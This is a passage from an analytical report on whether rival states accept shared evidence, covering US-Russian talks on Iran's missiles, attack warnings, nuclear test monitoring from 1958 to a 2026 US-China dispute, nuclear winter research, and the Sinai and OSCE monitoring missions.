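The accuracy of the warhead forecast is hard to judge because the forecast was conditional. At a June 2009 briefing for UN diplomats (EastWest Institute, 2009), members of the team explained that their six-year estimate assumed Iran had no secret enrichment plant. They also argued that Iran would have to end international monitoring first, which would alert everyone.

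The assumption about secret plants looked doubtful within four months, when the world learned in September 2009 that Iran had been developing a second enrichment facility near Qom. Young reports in *The Reconfiguration of European Missile Defense, Russia's Response and the Likely Implications* that Robert Gates, the American defense secretary, said the United States had known about the facility for some time. So the United States, one of the two governments the scientists hoped to advise, had evidence against a premise of their work while they were negotiating over wording.

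Iran had no known nuclear warhead in 2015, six years after the estimate was published. US intelligence did not believe it was building one in 2025 either, and American officials still maintained that Iran had not resumed work on weapon design since 2003, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, though Israeli intelligence was growing more worried. But the experts had estimated how long Iran would need if it tried, so if it never made a full attempt, their estimate was never tested.

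Iran did get much better at making the material for a bomb. The Arms Control Association (2024) calculated that by early 2024 Iran could have produced enough for one weapon in about a week, down from two to three months before the 2015 nuclear agreement. Postol, who helped write the reassuring 2009 report, warned in 2026 that Iran could make at least 11 bombs within weeks, according to The Statesman's *Iran can make at least 11 nuclear bombs within weeks*. American and Israeli attacks have since made any estimate less certain. JINSA, a Washington group that favors a hard line on Iran, emphasizes in *A New Baseline to Prevent a Nuclear Iran* (2026) that much more about the program is unknown today than in 2015.

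The missile forecasts were more accurate. The experts had estimated that Iran would need six to eight years, until 2015–2017, to build a missile that could carry 1,000 kg over 2,000 km. In January 2017 Iran tested the Khorramshahr, which it says can carry a heavier load that far. If that claim is roughly true, the experts' timing was about right, although they had expected Iran to use Scud-type technology and the Khorramshahr seems to have a better engine. Their forecast about intercontinental missiles has also held. In *Assessing Trump's Claims on Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* (March 2026), Rosemary Kelanic of Defense Priorities, a think tank that advocates American restraint, judged that Iran still lacked the ability to build an effective one.

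### Did the report change American missile defense?

On 17 September 2009, four months after the report, President Obama canceled the Polish and Czech sites. The EastWest Institute, citing The Wall Street Journal, says its report played a role. Holloway said only that the decision and its framing were "very close to the conclusion of our report".

The Journal's story that day, *U.S. Shelves Nuclear-Missile Shield* (2009), gives less support than this suggests. It mentions the report once, as one of several expert views that had questioned the official timetable for an Iranian long-range missile, and does not name the report as a cause.

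The administration gave other reasons. The White House's *Fact Sheet on U.S. Missile Defense Policy* (2009) cites a new intelligence assessment and better interceptors. According to Harvey's *Obama Shifts Gears on Missile Defense*, Gates said these two factors had driven the decision "almost exclusively". The new assessment matched the scientists' view that Iran's intercontinental missiles were coming more slowly than expected. But it also found that Iran's shorter-range missiles were coming faster, which was not the message of the joint report. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the old plan was meant to defend against three to five missiles, while the real threat was hundreds. The United States therefore replaced the canceled sites with a larger system that it could deploy six or seven years sooner.

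A third explanation is political. In February 2009 Obama had sent Medvedev a secret letter. *Our Missile-Defense Race Against Iran* (Berman, 2009), a critical opinion piece, describes it as an offer to give up the sites in return for Russian help on Iran. Gates denied that any such bargain led to the decision.

The one direct way the report could have mattered was through Jones, who had helped start the project and became Obama's national security adviser. The EastWest Institute (EWI) records in *EWI's 2009 U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment on Iran* that the experts briefed him in February 2009, three months before publication. They also briefed the Russian foreign minister and the head of Russia's Security Council. An adviser who already knows that Russian scientists will sign a moderate estimate may find it easier to recommend one. But nobody has shown that Jones used the report this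 way, and the intelligence review, the cheaper interceptors and the wish for better relations would probably have produced the same decision without it.

The scientists have a better claim to have influenced the two presidents' decision in July 2009 to have their governments assess missile threats together. Dvorkin thought their work had largely informed that decision.

### The official talks

The leaked U.S. State Department cable *U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment Talks* (2010) records the second round of these talks, a full-day meeting on 22 December 2009. Vann Van Diepen, an acting assistant secretary of state, led the Americans. Vladimir Nazarov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, led a team that included officers from the defense ministry, the space agency and the FSB, the domestic security service.

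Evgeny Zudin of the Russian defense ministry began by saying that neither Iran nor North Korea posed a missile threat or would pose one in the near future. He said Iran had taken 1960s Scud technology almost as far as it would go. He also said the Sejjil missile needed another two or three years of tests and that Iran would not deploy it for five or six years. The Americans replied that they would not be surprised to see a few in service within a year. They described three ways Iran might get longer-range missiles: combining several of its existing engines, copying a North Korean missile called the BM-25, or building bigger solid-fuel motors.

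The two sides disagreed even about the range of the modified Shahab-3, a missile Iran had been flying for years. The Americans thought it could carry 600 kg over 2,000 km, because Iran had been trying to buy aluminum alloys and a lighter airframe would fly farther. The Russians had seen it fly no more than 1,700 km, and they thought it had done so only with the warhead cut to about 250 kg, which made it pointless as a weapon. The table adds the estimates from the joint report and from the Russian specialists whom Dvorkin cites. Its last column converts all four estimates to a 600 kg load, using Dvorkin's rule of thumb that each kilogram removed adds about a kilometer of range.

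| Estimate | Load and range given | Rough range with 600 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Joint report of May 2009 | 1,000 kg over 1,100 km | 1,500 km |
| Russian specialists cited by Dvorkin | 1,000 kg over 1,500 km | 1,900 km |
| Russian delegation | 250 kg over 1,600–1,700 km | 1,300 km |
| American delegation | 600 kg over 2,000 km | 2,000 km |

On this conversion, the retired Russian general was much closer to the Americans than to the Russian government. Nationality alone did not determine what an expert believed about the missile, but the official positions were at the two extremes, as one would expect from each government's policy on missile defense.

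The sharpest dispute was over the BM-25, a missile that the Americans believed North Korea had developed from the Soviet R-27 submarine missile and sold to Iran. Published reports said that Iran had received nineteen. The Russians called the missile mysterious, and later a myth. They said that nobody had tested it and questioned why Iran would buy an untested missile. The Americans answered that North Korea had exported another missile after a single flight, and that Iran might want to copy the BM-25's engines.

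The Americans also drew evidence from photographs of the Safir space rocket that Iran had put on the internet. Their analysts used the weld lines on the second stage to work out the size of its two tanks, and from that the ratio of fuel to oxidizer. The ratio matched the R-27's propellants, not a Scud's, and the small steering engines also looked like the R-27's. The Russians doubted that anyone could measure so precisely from photographs, and asked whether the Americans had a picture of the missile itself in Iran. The Americans had none, but said North Korea had paraded the missile through Pyongyang. The Russians replied that they had watched the video and seen a different missile.

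The Russian questions were reasonable. According to Truthout's *Russians Refuted US Claim of Iranian Missile Threat to Europe*, the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London found in 2010 that the Safir had not used the main engine associated with the BM-25, which would be odd if Iran had nineteen BM-25s. But the missile did exist. North Korea paraded it in October 2010 and test-fired it in 2016, mostly without success, and many analysts think the Khorramshahr was derived from it. On the Sejjil, Russia's slower timetable seems to have been more accurate. The Iran Primer's *Long-Range Missiles a Decade Away*, written after the talks, still refers to prototypes.

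So each government was right about some things, but neither persuaded the other, partly for lack of evidence. The Americans promised three times to bring more evidence to the next round, and some of what they knew presumably came from sources they could not reveal. But they also mentioned direct evidence that other countries had presented to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group that coordinates export controls. Russia belongs to that group, so its officials could have heard this evidence, and they remained unconvinced.

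The two sides also used different standards of proof. Russia held that a missile that had not flown 2,000 km could not be assumed to fly that far, since parts might burn through or the missile might break up. The United States thought that a country that had already reached 1,700 km would not find 2,000 km much harder. They disagreed about what to conclude when tests are missing, so more photographs would not have resolved the dispute.

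Vladimir Yermakov of the Russian foreign ministry handed out a framework that defined a threat as requiring both capability and intention. If either was missing, the threat was hypothetical. In Moscow's view, Iran had no intention of attacking Russia or the United States, so even a good Iranian missile would count only as a "challenge". Even if the Americans had won every technical argument, Russia could still have concluded under this definition that Iran posed no real threat and that missile defense was therefore unjustified. Van Diepen seems to have noticed this. After Yermakov read out Russia's findings at the end of the day, Van Diepen replied, "Based on common data, we have different perceptions," and said the Americans would have drawn a different conclusion in each case.

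Nazarov wanted a confidential joint document by the end of 2010. According to Interfax (2010), the American side still described the assessment as under way that May. The assessment was over by August 2011. Weitz (2011), in *Getting to 'Yes' on Missile Defense*, reported that the technical experts' views overlapped considerably but the policy strategists disagreed fundamentally. Many of the Russians did not believe that Washington could be more worried about Iran's few missiles than about Russia's huge arsenal. They therefore assumed that the Iranian threat was a pretext and gave little credence to American estimates of Iran's missiles.

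Weitz (2010) found in *Illusive Visions and Practical Realities* that more Russians were accepting the American view of Iran. They might have been responding to the talks, but during the same period Iran had also launched missiles and been caught building the plant near Qom.

Rivalry does not explain all of this. Israeli and American intelligence are about as close as two services get, but Levitt points out that they reached different conclusions from the same information before the 2025 war with Iran. Just Security's *Why War Why Now* reports that when President Trump was told US intelligence did not think Iran was building a weapon, he replied "I don't care what she said", referring to his own director of national intelligence.

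### Warnings about a single attack

Rivals have sometimes acted within days on each other's warnings about a specific attack. Accepting such a warning requires much less of a state than accepting a joint assessment, which involves agreeing to a general view of the world.

In December 2017 the CIA told Russia about a group planning attacks in St. Petersburg. The FSB arrested seven suspected Islamic State supporters and said they had planned a suicide bombing. On 17 December President Putin telephoned President Trump to thank him. The Kremlin named the Kazan Cathedral as a target and said the information had been enough to find and detain the group. Russia acted on the tip even though relations were poor, less than a year after US intelligence had accused Putin of interfering in the American election. Putin thanked Trump for another tip in December 2019.

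The New York Times reported in February 2022 that, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, US officials had met senior Chinese officials about half a dozen times over three months, shown them intelligence on the Russian buildup, and asked them to urge Moscow not to invade. The Chinese replied that they did not think an invasion was coming. US officials said that after one meeting in December 2021, the United States learned that Beijing had passed the information to Moscow and told the Russians that Washington was trying to sow discord.

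That last part rests on anonymous American officials with an interest in embarrassing China. China's ambassador in Washington, Qin Gang, later denied that his government had known of the war in advance. The disbelief may well have been genuine. Many officials in France and Germany, both American allies, also doubted that Russia would invade, partly because it looked like a bad idea for Russia and partly because they remembered American intelligence on Iraq. Everyone could see the troops in commercial satellite pictures, but only a small circle could check whether Putin had decided to use them, so the dispute was again about intention.

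In 2024 the United States warned two hostile governments about Islamic State attacks, and both attacks happened. Under a policy called the "duty to warn", American agencies must generally alert people, including foreigners, when they learn that someone intends to kill them. On 3 January two bombs killed more than 90 people in the Iranian city of Kerman, at a ceremony for Qassem Soleimani, the general an American drone had killed four years earlier. Three weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington had privately warned Tehran. US officials told the paper that the warning was early enough and specific enough about the location to have been useful. They had an interest in saying so, and it is not clear whether Iranian officers disbelieved the warning or failed to find the bombers.

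The Russian case is better documented. On 7 March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow publicly warned Americans to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for the next 48 hours. The United States also warned the Russian authorities privately, and The Washington Post later reported that US officials had named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of Moscow, as a possible target. On 19 March Putin told the FSB's leaders that Western statements about possible attacks were provocative and resembled blackmail. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall.

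The FSB may have taken the warning more seriously than Putin did. On the day of the embassy's alert, it announced that it had stopped an Islamic State attack on a Moscow synagogue, and its officers could have believed they had dealt with the danger. The alert's 48-hour window had also passed long before the attack. Alexander Bortnikov, the head of the FSB, later said the American information had been general. If the Post is right about the venue, this is a poor excuse, but neither government has published the message.

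### Why some warnings work

The United States and Russia faced the same enemy in 2017 and in March 2024, so a shared enemy cannot explain the difference between the two cases. The war in Ukraine had made Russia far more suspicious by 2024, and an embassy alert eight days before a presidential election could easily look like an attempt to frighten voters. The war also made the Americans more careful. According to The New York Times, they shared only the necessary minimum for fear of exposing their sources. This trade-off between transparency and security made the warning less useful, whether or not Russia believed it.

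One further report suggests that detail mattered at least as much as suspicion. Reuters reported in April 2024 that Iran, too, had warned Russia of a major attack, after interrogating suspects in the Kerman bombings. Iran was by then a close military partner of Moscow with no reason to frighten Russian voters. Its warning reportedly lacked a time and an exact target, and it did not prevent the attack either. (The Kremlin said that it knew nothing of any such warning.)

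The CIA's 2017 tip was detailed enough for the FSB to check. Officers who can identify a suspect don't need to trust the CIA, because they can watch the suspect for a few days and search a flat. Even if they had thought the tip had only a one-in-ten chance of being true, it would have been worth acting on, because checking it took little effort compared with the harm a bomb in a cathedral would do. A warning that some concert in a city of 13 million people may come under attack takes much more effort to act on, and officers cannot confirm it until the attack happens.

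China had even more to lose by acting on the American intelligence. It would have had to confront its most important partner on the word of its main rival. If the Americans were wrong or lying, the confrontation would have damaged that partnership, which Beijing suspected was their aim. Russia was in a similar position over Iran's missiles. If it had accepted the American estimate, it would have given up its best argument against missile defenses that it thought were aimed at Russia.

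Common interests also change. At the talks in December 2009, an FSB officer, Anatoliy Raikevich, said his service had set up fake companies to catch Iranian buyers of missile technology, and promised to keep Iran's successes small. This was the only subject on which the two delegations did not disagree. By 2025, Russia had expanded its own production of the Iranian-designed Shahed drone, and Iran was looking to Moscow for help with long-range weapons (Lamson and Notte 2025).

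## When have rivals accepted evidence gathered by scientists or a third party?

At the talks on Iran's missiles, each government brought its own evidence and reached its own conclusion. Rivals have sometimes let a joint team of scientists, an international organization or a third country gather the evidence instead. They have the most experience of this with nuclear tests, because Washington and Moscow began arguing in the 1950s about whether instruments could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake.

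### The Geneva experts of 1958

The United States would not negotiate a test ban until scientists had agreed on how to police one. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but he gave way in May 1958. The US secretary of state said the scientists would need no political guidance. But according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the American delegation had one member who opposed a ban, one who favored it and a "neutral" chairman, James Fisk.

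Experts from eight countries, four on each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They agreed that sound waves, radio pulses and radioactive debris would reveal most explosions above ground. A deep underground test gives off only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. But an explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. If at least five well-placed stations clearly record which way the ground first moved, analysts can usually recognize an earthquake.

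The number of stations mattered politically because foreigners would help run the ones on Soviet soil. To police explosions down to one kiloton, the West first wanted about 650 stations and the Soviets 100. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for the CIA, describes how the two sides avoided this dispute by designing the system for explosions down to five kilotons instead. The West then asked for 160 to 170 stations and the Soviets for 130, and the Soviets accepted the Western figure just before the talks ended. That figure meant 15 to 20 stations in the Soviet Union, each with 30 or more staff. The Eastern delegations had suggested relying partly on existing national stations, but a government could easily falsify those stations' records to make an explosion look like an earthquake.

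Even the full network would have left 20 to 100 events a year of five kilotons or more unidentified, and inspectors would have had to visit the sites. The Soviet delegation accepted inspections in principle and agreed to let foreign observers fly on Soviet aircraft collecting air samples. Many of the Americans had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a ban it could secretly break. They changed their minds, partly because the Soviets kept pressing for a more sensitive system than the West was proposing. Scoville predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught cheating. The Soviets openly resumed testing in September 1961.

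### The American reversal

The Geneva experts had based the underground part of their report on a single explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada. In October 1958 the United States carried out several more underground tests in the Hardtack II series. The seismic signals were about 60% as strong as expected, and the first movement of the ground was harder to read. An American working group concluded that what the experts had said about five-kiloton events applied "more nearly to about 20 KT".

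The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records the meeting at which US officials decided to reopen the question. Fisk told them that explosions were almost as easy to detect as before but harder to distinguish from earthquakes, and that further tests could raise or lower the figures. The officials agreed to show the data to the Soviet delegation before releasing it at home, because releasing it at home first would cast doubt on their motives.

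Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data. When the experts met again in November 1959, the Americans also presented a new theory, called decoupling. Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation had calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. If they were right, monitors might miss a bomb 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. One Soviet scientist answered that a cavity would make essentially no difference, and another said it might even strengthen the signal.

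The two sides could not agree on what the Hardtack explosions showed either. Each fitted its own formula for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The American and Soviet formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons and diverge for smaller explosions. At one kiloton, the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so the two sides differed widely on how many earthquakes a year monitors would have to tell apart from a one-kiloton test. The Americans estimated 25,000 and the Soviets 3,000.

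The Soviets reached their result by excluding the smaller explosions and recalculating some of the other readings. John Tukey, an American mathematician, told them that other statisticians would look at anyone who did this "in a very peculiar way". Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. Even Hans Bethe, who wanted a test ban, defended the decoupling theory alongside Latter, who opposed one. But Barth found no instruction from Washington to emphasize disagreement, and no evidence that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments.

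Later experiments suggest that both sides had erred in the direction that suited their governments. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*, report that decoupling weakened the signal by a factor of about 60 in a 1966 American test in a Mississippi salt cavity, and by a factor of about 30 in a larger Soviet test in 1976. Both reductions were much smaller than the theory had predicted.

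The Americans were right to revise the 1958 findings, since nobody should design a worldwide network around data from one explosion. But the Soviets had accepted foreign posts, observers and inspections to get an agreed report, and the new data implied many more inspections. The Americans treated the report as a finding that better data could change, while the chief Soviet expert, Yevgeny Fedorov, treated it as binding. The two governments never resolved this disagreement, and the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground explosions.

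### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that nobody could reliably verify a ban. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes how physicists on both sides set out to answer that objection themselves.

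At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed jointly run seismic stations around American and Soviet test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a close adviser to Gorbachev, sought his government's approval over the weekend and signed an agreement. The first American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported on the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site.

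The teams set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk site and put the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 meters deep, away from surface noise. They recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use, which can help reveal a small nuclear test during an earthquake. In a Norwegian recording from 1979, only a distant earthquake is visible between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but a half-kiloton Soviet test appears as a sharp spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz.

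The scientists also set off chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves. The measurements were relevant to an American accusation that the Soviet Union had tested bombs above the 150-kiloton limit in a 1974 treaty. Some American seismologists had argued that the officials making the accusation were not allowing for the fact that rock in Kazakhstan weakens seismic waves less than rock in Nevada, which makes the same bomb look bigger. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, the project showed that the accusation was mistaken. Soviet censors had been cutting articles about the alleged violations out of Western journals, even those that denied any violation.

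The Soviet authorities kept the Americans off the test site but let them choose where to put the stations and gave them geological data. The United States was less open. When a Soviet delegation came in November 1986 to choose sites around the Nevada test range, the State Department would not let it enter Nevada, so it had to choose them without seeing them. Soviet seismologists did not get to Nevada until 1988.

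Velikhov used the same contacts to open other secret sites to visitors, and their findings did not always help Moscow. In 1987 an American group that included three members of Congress toured a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk. They could see that it was an early-warning radar, unsuitable for directing missile defenses in battle, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade early-warning radars at that location, as Washington had been saying. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation two years later. At another site, which a Pentagon publication had linked to a secret missile-defense program, the Americans found only low-powered lasers.

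The seismic project affected opinion sooner than policy. In August 1986, a month after the seismologists arrived, the House of Representatives voted to stop US tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union also refrained. Von Hippel and colleagues say the Soviet display of openness had a "dramatic impact" on the House. They took part in these events, so they may overstate its effect, though the timing fits. The Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The project also showed that the Soviet Union would allow monitors in before it could show much about how accurate their monitoring was, because the Soviet moratorium lasted through 1986 and there were no Soviet nuclear tests to record.

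Scientists may now find it harder to arrange such a project with China. China has held the American seismologist Youlin Chen, who has studied underground tests, on spying charges since November 2024, according to *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026). Senator Edward Markey, who worked on the 1986 House measure as a congressman, calls the detention wrongful.

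### The Group of Scientific Experts

Another group of seismologists had been working with official backing since 1976, but had received much less publicity. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, traces it to two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson. After an expert meeting in 1973, they concluded that occasional conferences would never produce a monitoring system and that scientists needed a permanent group with a mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts and asked it to specify a network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centers that would process their data.

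The group sorted the data into two levels. Each station would routinely report a few figures for every signal it detected, such as arrival time, frequency and amplitude, and other countries could ask for the full recording of any event that looked interesting. The experts tested the idea in three large trials. In the first, in 1984, stations sent mainly the basic figures over the telex network that weather services used. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged full recordings, and centers in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analyzed the results. A United Nations document from that period lists Chinese, Indian, Pakistani and Iranian experts among the contributors, as well as Americans and Soviets.

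For the third trial, which began in January 1995, the group built a prototype of a single international center. The prototype received data from more than 200 facilities, according to North and Stead, and the permanent center in Vienna took over from it on 20 February 2000.

These experts avoided the quarrels of 1959 partly because they were practicing mainly on natural earthquakes, so no country was being accused. They could settle formats and methods before anyone knew which country a particular result would hurt. With centers in both Moscow and Virginia, each side could also check its analysis against the other's. Governments negotiated the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for their own reasons, not because of the group's twenty years of good technical work. The group contributed by having a tested design ready when they did.

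### The International Data Centre and the 2026 dispute

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network will have 337 facilities when complete, and 307 were certified by February 2026. They detect seismic waves, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. Their data goes to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where computers search for events and analysts check the results. The analysts work out when and where each event happened and how large it was, and screen out those that look natural. Every member state can get the same raw recordings and processed lists. The analysts do not declare that a country has tested a bomb, because the treaty leaves that judgment to governments.

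This arrangement gives a country with few seismologists access to what the United States sees. It also protects the center, which would soon have to defend its funding and its access to data if it had to find one of its largest members guilty of a violation. However, governments can still reach opposite conclusions from the same recordings.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, accused China of having conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and of hiding it by decoupling, a way of muffling a blast's seismic signal. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that Washington had never before directly accused China of breaking the test ban. A Chinese spokesman called the charge groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

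Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organization (CTBTO), said the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion on that date. After US officials gave an exact time, 09:18 UTC, he said in a statement that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were "far below that level", so nobody could confidently determine their cause from the network's data alone.

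Independent specialists could not settle the question either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal from the Lop Nur region, where China used to test, with a pattern that either an explosion or an earthquake could produce. The two are especially hard to tell apart when only one good station has recorded the signal, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese research institute, points out that the coordinates Floyd gave are well over 100 kilometers from the test site. This helps China's case only a little, because seismologists cannot locate such weak events precisely. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, was much more certain. Newsday reported that he told the Geneva conference the signals indicated a single explosion and were not typical of mining.

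The 1959 formulas show how much a yield estimate depends on knowing the local geology. Yeaw put the magnitude at 2.75, which is about 126 tons by the American formula and about 7 tons by the Soviet one. Neither formula was meant for Chinese rock or for such small explosions, and modern methods are better. The current American estimate is 10 tons. If China did muffle the explosion in a cavity, the true yield could have been many times larger. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies of Sciences report that put the reduction in the seismic signal at 20 to 40 times in rock, compared with a record of 70 in salt.

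The shared data therefore ruled out a large, unconcealed test, and both governments had to make arguments consistent with that. But the data could not show whether a tiny signal came from a bomb. Stations closer to the site would help, because seismologists could compare a new signal with recordings of past Chinese tests. Yeaw said China had refused to allow any as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada site. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that the State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the organization's access to its seismic sensors. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but only once it is in force, and nine countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

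American officials drew a different lesson. On 30 September 2026 they set off a chemical explosion underground to get better at spotting low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times (2026). Eight days later, Yeaw argued that the network could not verify a complete ban, speaking at an event that the US delegation had announced with a reference to "an unverifiable treaty". He was right about the smallest tests, but that is as much a reason to add stations and inspections as to drop the treaty. Britain, France and the United States had themselves proposed talks in May on detecting tests of any size.

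The two governments have been discussing the allegation quietly. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) cites a CNN report that China proposed that each country visit the other's weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied it.

### Nuclear winter

Scientists have also tried to warn both superpowers about a danger that neither could measure in advance. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations in the journal *Science* suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for months and cause a "nuclear winter." They estimated that temperatures in continental interiors could drop to between −15 and −25°C after a 5,000-megaton war.

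The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or oceans. In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran a simple three-dimensional model and also found severe cooling. But they had adapted an American climate model, so their result was less independent than it looked. In 1986 two American climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, argued that heat from the oceans and rain washing out the smoke would make the cooling much milder, closer to a "nuclear autumn". The predictions depended heavily on quantities nobody knew, especially how much smoke the fires would make and how high it would rise.

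The broadest assessment came from SCOPE, an environmental committee of the International Council of Scientific Unions. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, worked on its project on the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War, or ENUWAR. In two volumes published in 1985 and 1986, they concluded that more people could die of hunger than from the explosions, many of them in countries that no bomb had hit. This finding was more robust than the original forecast because it did not depend on a deep freeze. A few degrees of cooling in the growing season can ruin a harvest, and a war would also cut off trade in food, fuel and fertilizer.

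Reagan and Gorbachev both referred to the research on nuclear winter. In a February 1985 interview Reagan spoke of scientists who thought a nuclear war might leave no victor, and recalled a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July. Gorbachev told an interviewer in 2000 that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. But he said this long afterwards, and he also had economic reasons to want fewer weapons. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years before anyone published the calculations. In 1985 the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible, but concluded that the United States should continue its existing policies, including missile defense. The research probably encouraged both leaders to do what they already wanted to do, but it is hard to find a decision that either made because of it.

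Scientists still disagree about how much the smoke from a nuclear war would cool the climate. Starting in 2007, newer climate models revived the more alarming forecasts, but researchers at Los Alamos have since disputed how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

### The Sinai Field Mission

Egypt and Israel, which had fought in the Sinai desert in 1973, agreed in September 1975 that Israeli forces would pull back from the Mitla and Giddi passes, the main routes through the mountains for tanks. Neither country wanted to leave the passes unwatched or let the other watch them alone, so the United States monitored them for both. The Sinai Field Mission, a team of no more than 200 American civilians, began work there in February 1976.

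The Americans buried seismic and acoustic detectors near the approaches to the passes and added infrared beams, cameras and pressure-sensitive cables. When a sensor picked up movement, staff in one of three watch stations tried to see what had caused it. They reported any unauthorized movement to Egypt, Israel and the UN force in the area at the same time, so neither government could suspect that the other had heard first. Egypt and Israel each kept a surveillance station nearby, and the Americans checked that neither had brought in more than the agreed staff and light weapons.

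Over about four years the mission reported dozens of violations, nearly all minor, and neither side had to decide quickly whether a stray truck was the start of an invasion.

Several things helped the mission last, above all that both governments wanted the agreement to hold. The passes were narrow, and almost any military vehicle in them was a breach, so the Americans rarely had to interpret what they saw. Egypt and Israel could end the mission only by asking together. The United States was Israel's main arms supplier and so hardly neutral, but Egypt also wanted American help, and both countries could check the American reports against those from their own stations. Kydd's models of mediation also suggest that a rival can believe a messenger that isn't neutral. The early-warning work ended in January 1980, after the peace treaty had returned the area to Egypt, and a larger multinational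 force took over in the Sinai in 1982.

### The OSCE mission in Ukraine

The OSCE, the European security organization, sent unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine in March 2014. All its member states, including Russia and Ukraine, had to approve the mission and its renewals. Within weeks, war broke out in eastern Ukraine between Ukrainian forces and Russian-backed armed groups. The mission grew to several hundred international monitors, who patrolled both sides of the front line, flew drones, installed cameras and published their findings daily.

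In 2017 alone, the monitors recorded more than 400,000 ceasefire violations, a count that includes individual explosions and bursts of fire. They also helped arrange local truces so that workers could repair water pipes and power lines. But they usually reported what they had seen and heard without assigning blame, and they could not punish anyone. Armed men turned back their patrols, most often in areas outside government control, and jammed or shot down their drones.

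For a time the mission also worked with something close to a joint warning center, the Joint Centre for Control and Coordination. It was supposed to help stop the shooting and help the monitors get access. Ukrainian and Russian officers staffed it together from 2014 until Russia withdrew its officers in December 2017.

In early 2022 the Russian army gathered in Russia and Belarus, where the OSCE monitors had no mandate. Monitors would have added little there, since the buildup was already widely known. After the invasion on 24 February, the OSCE evacuated its staff. Russia then refused to renew the mission, which formally ended on 31 March.

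### Collecting, interpreting and interfering

The table compares the cases by who controlled each step.

| Case | Who collected the data | Who interpreted them | Could one side block or distort them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system of 1958, never built | International staff at posts in many countries | Experts from both blocs, who split by nationality in 1959 | Foreign staff would have made falsification difficult, but a host could have refused to admit them |
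| Seismic stations of 1986 | American and Soviet seismologists together | The same scientists | Yes, by refusing access, as the United States did in Nevada |
| Test-ban monitoring network | Stations in nearly 100 countries | The Vienna center processes the data and governments judge | A country can withhold its own stations' data but not its neighbors' |
| Nuclear winter studies | Nobody could observe the event, so scientists used models | Scientists from many countries | Hardly, since others could run models of their own |
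| Sinai Field Mission | American civilians | The Americans identified movements, and Egypt and Israel decided how to respond | Not easily, and neither could expel the mission alone |
| OSCE mission in Ukraine | Monitors from OSCE member states | The mission described events, usually without assigning blame | Yes, by stopping patrols, jamming drones or vetoing renewal |

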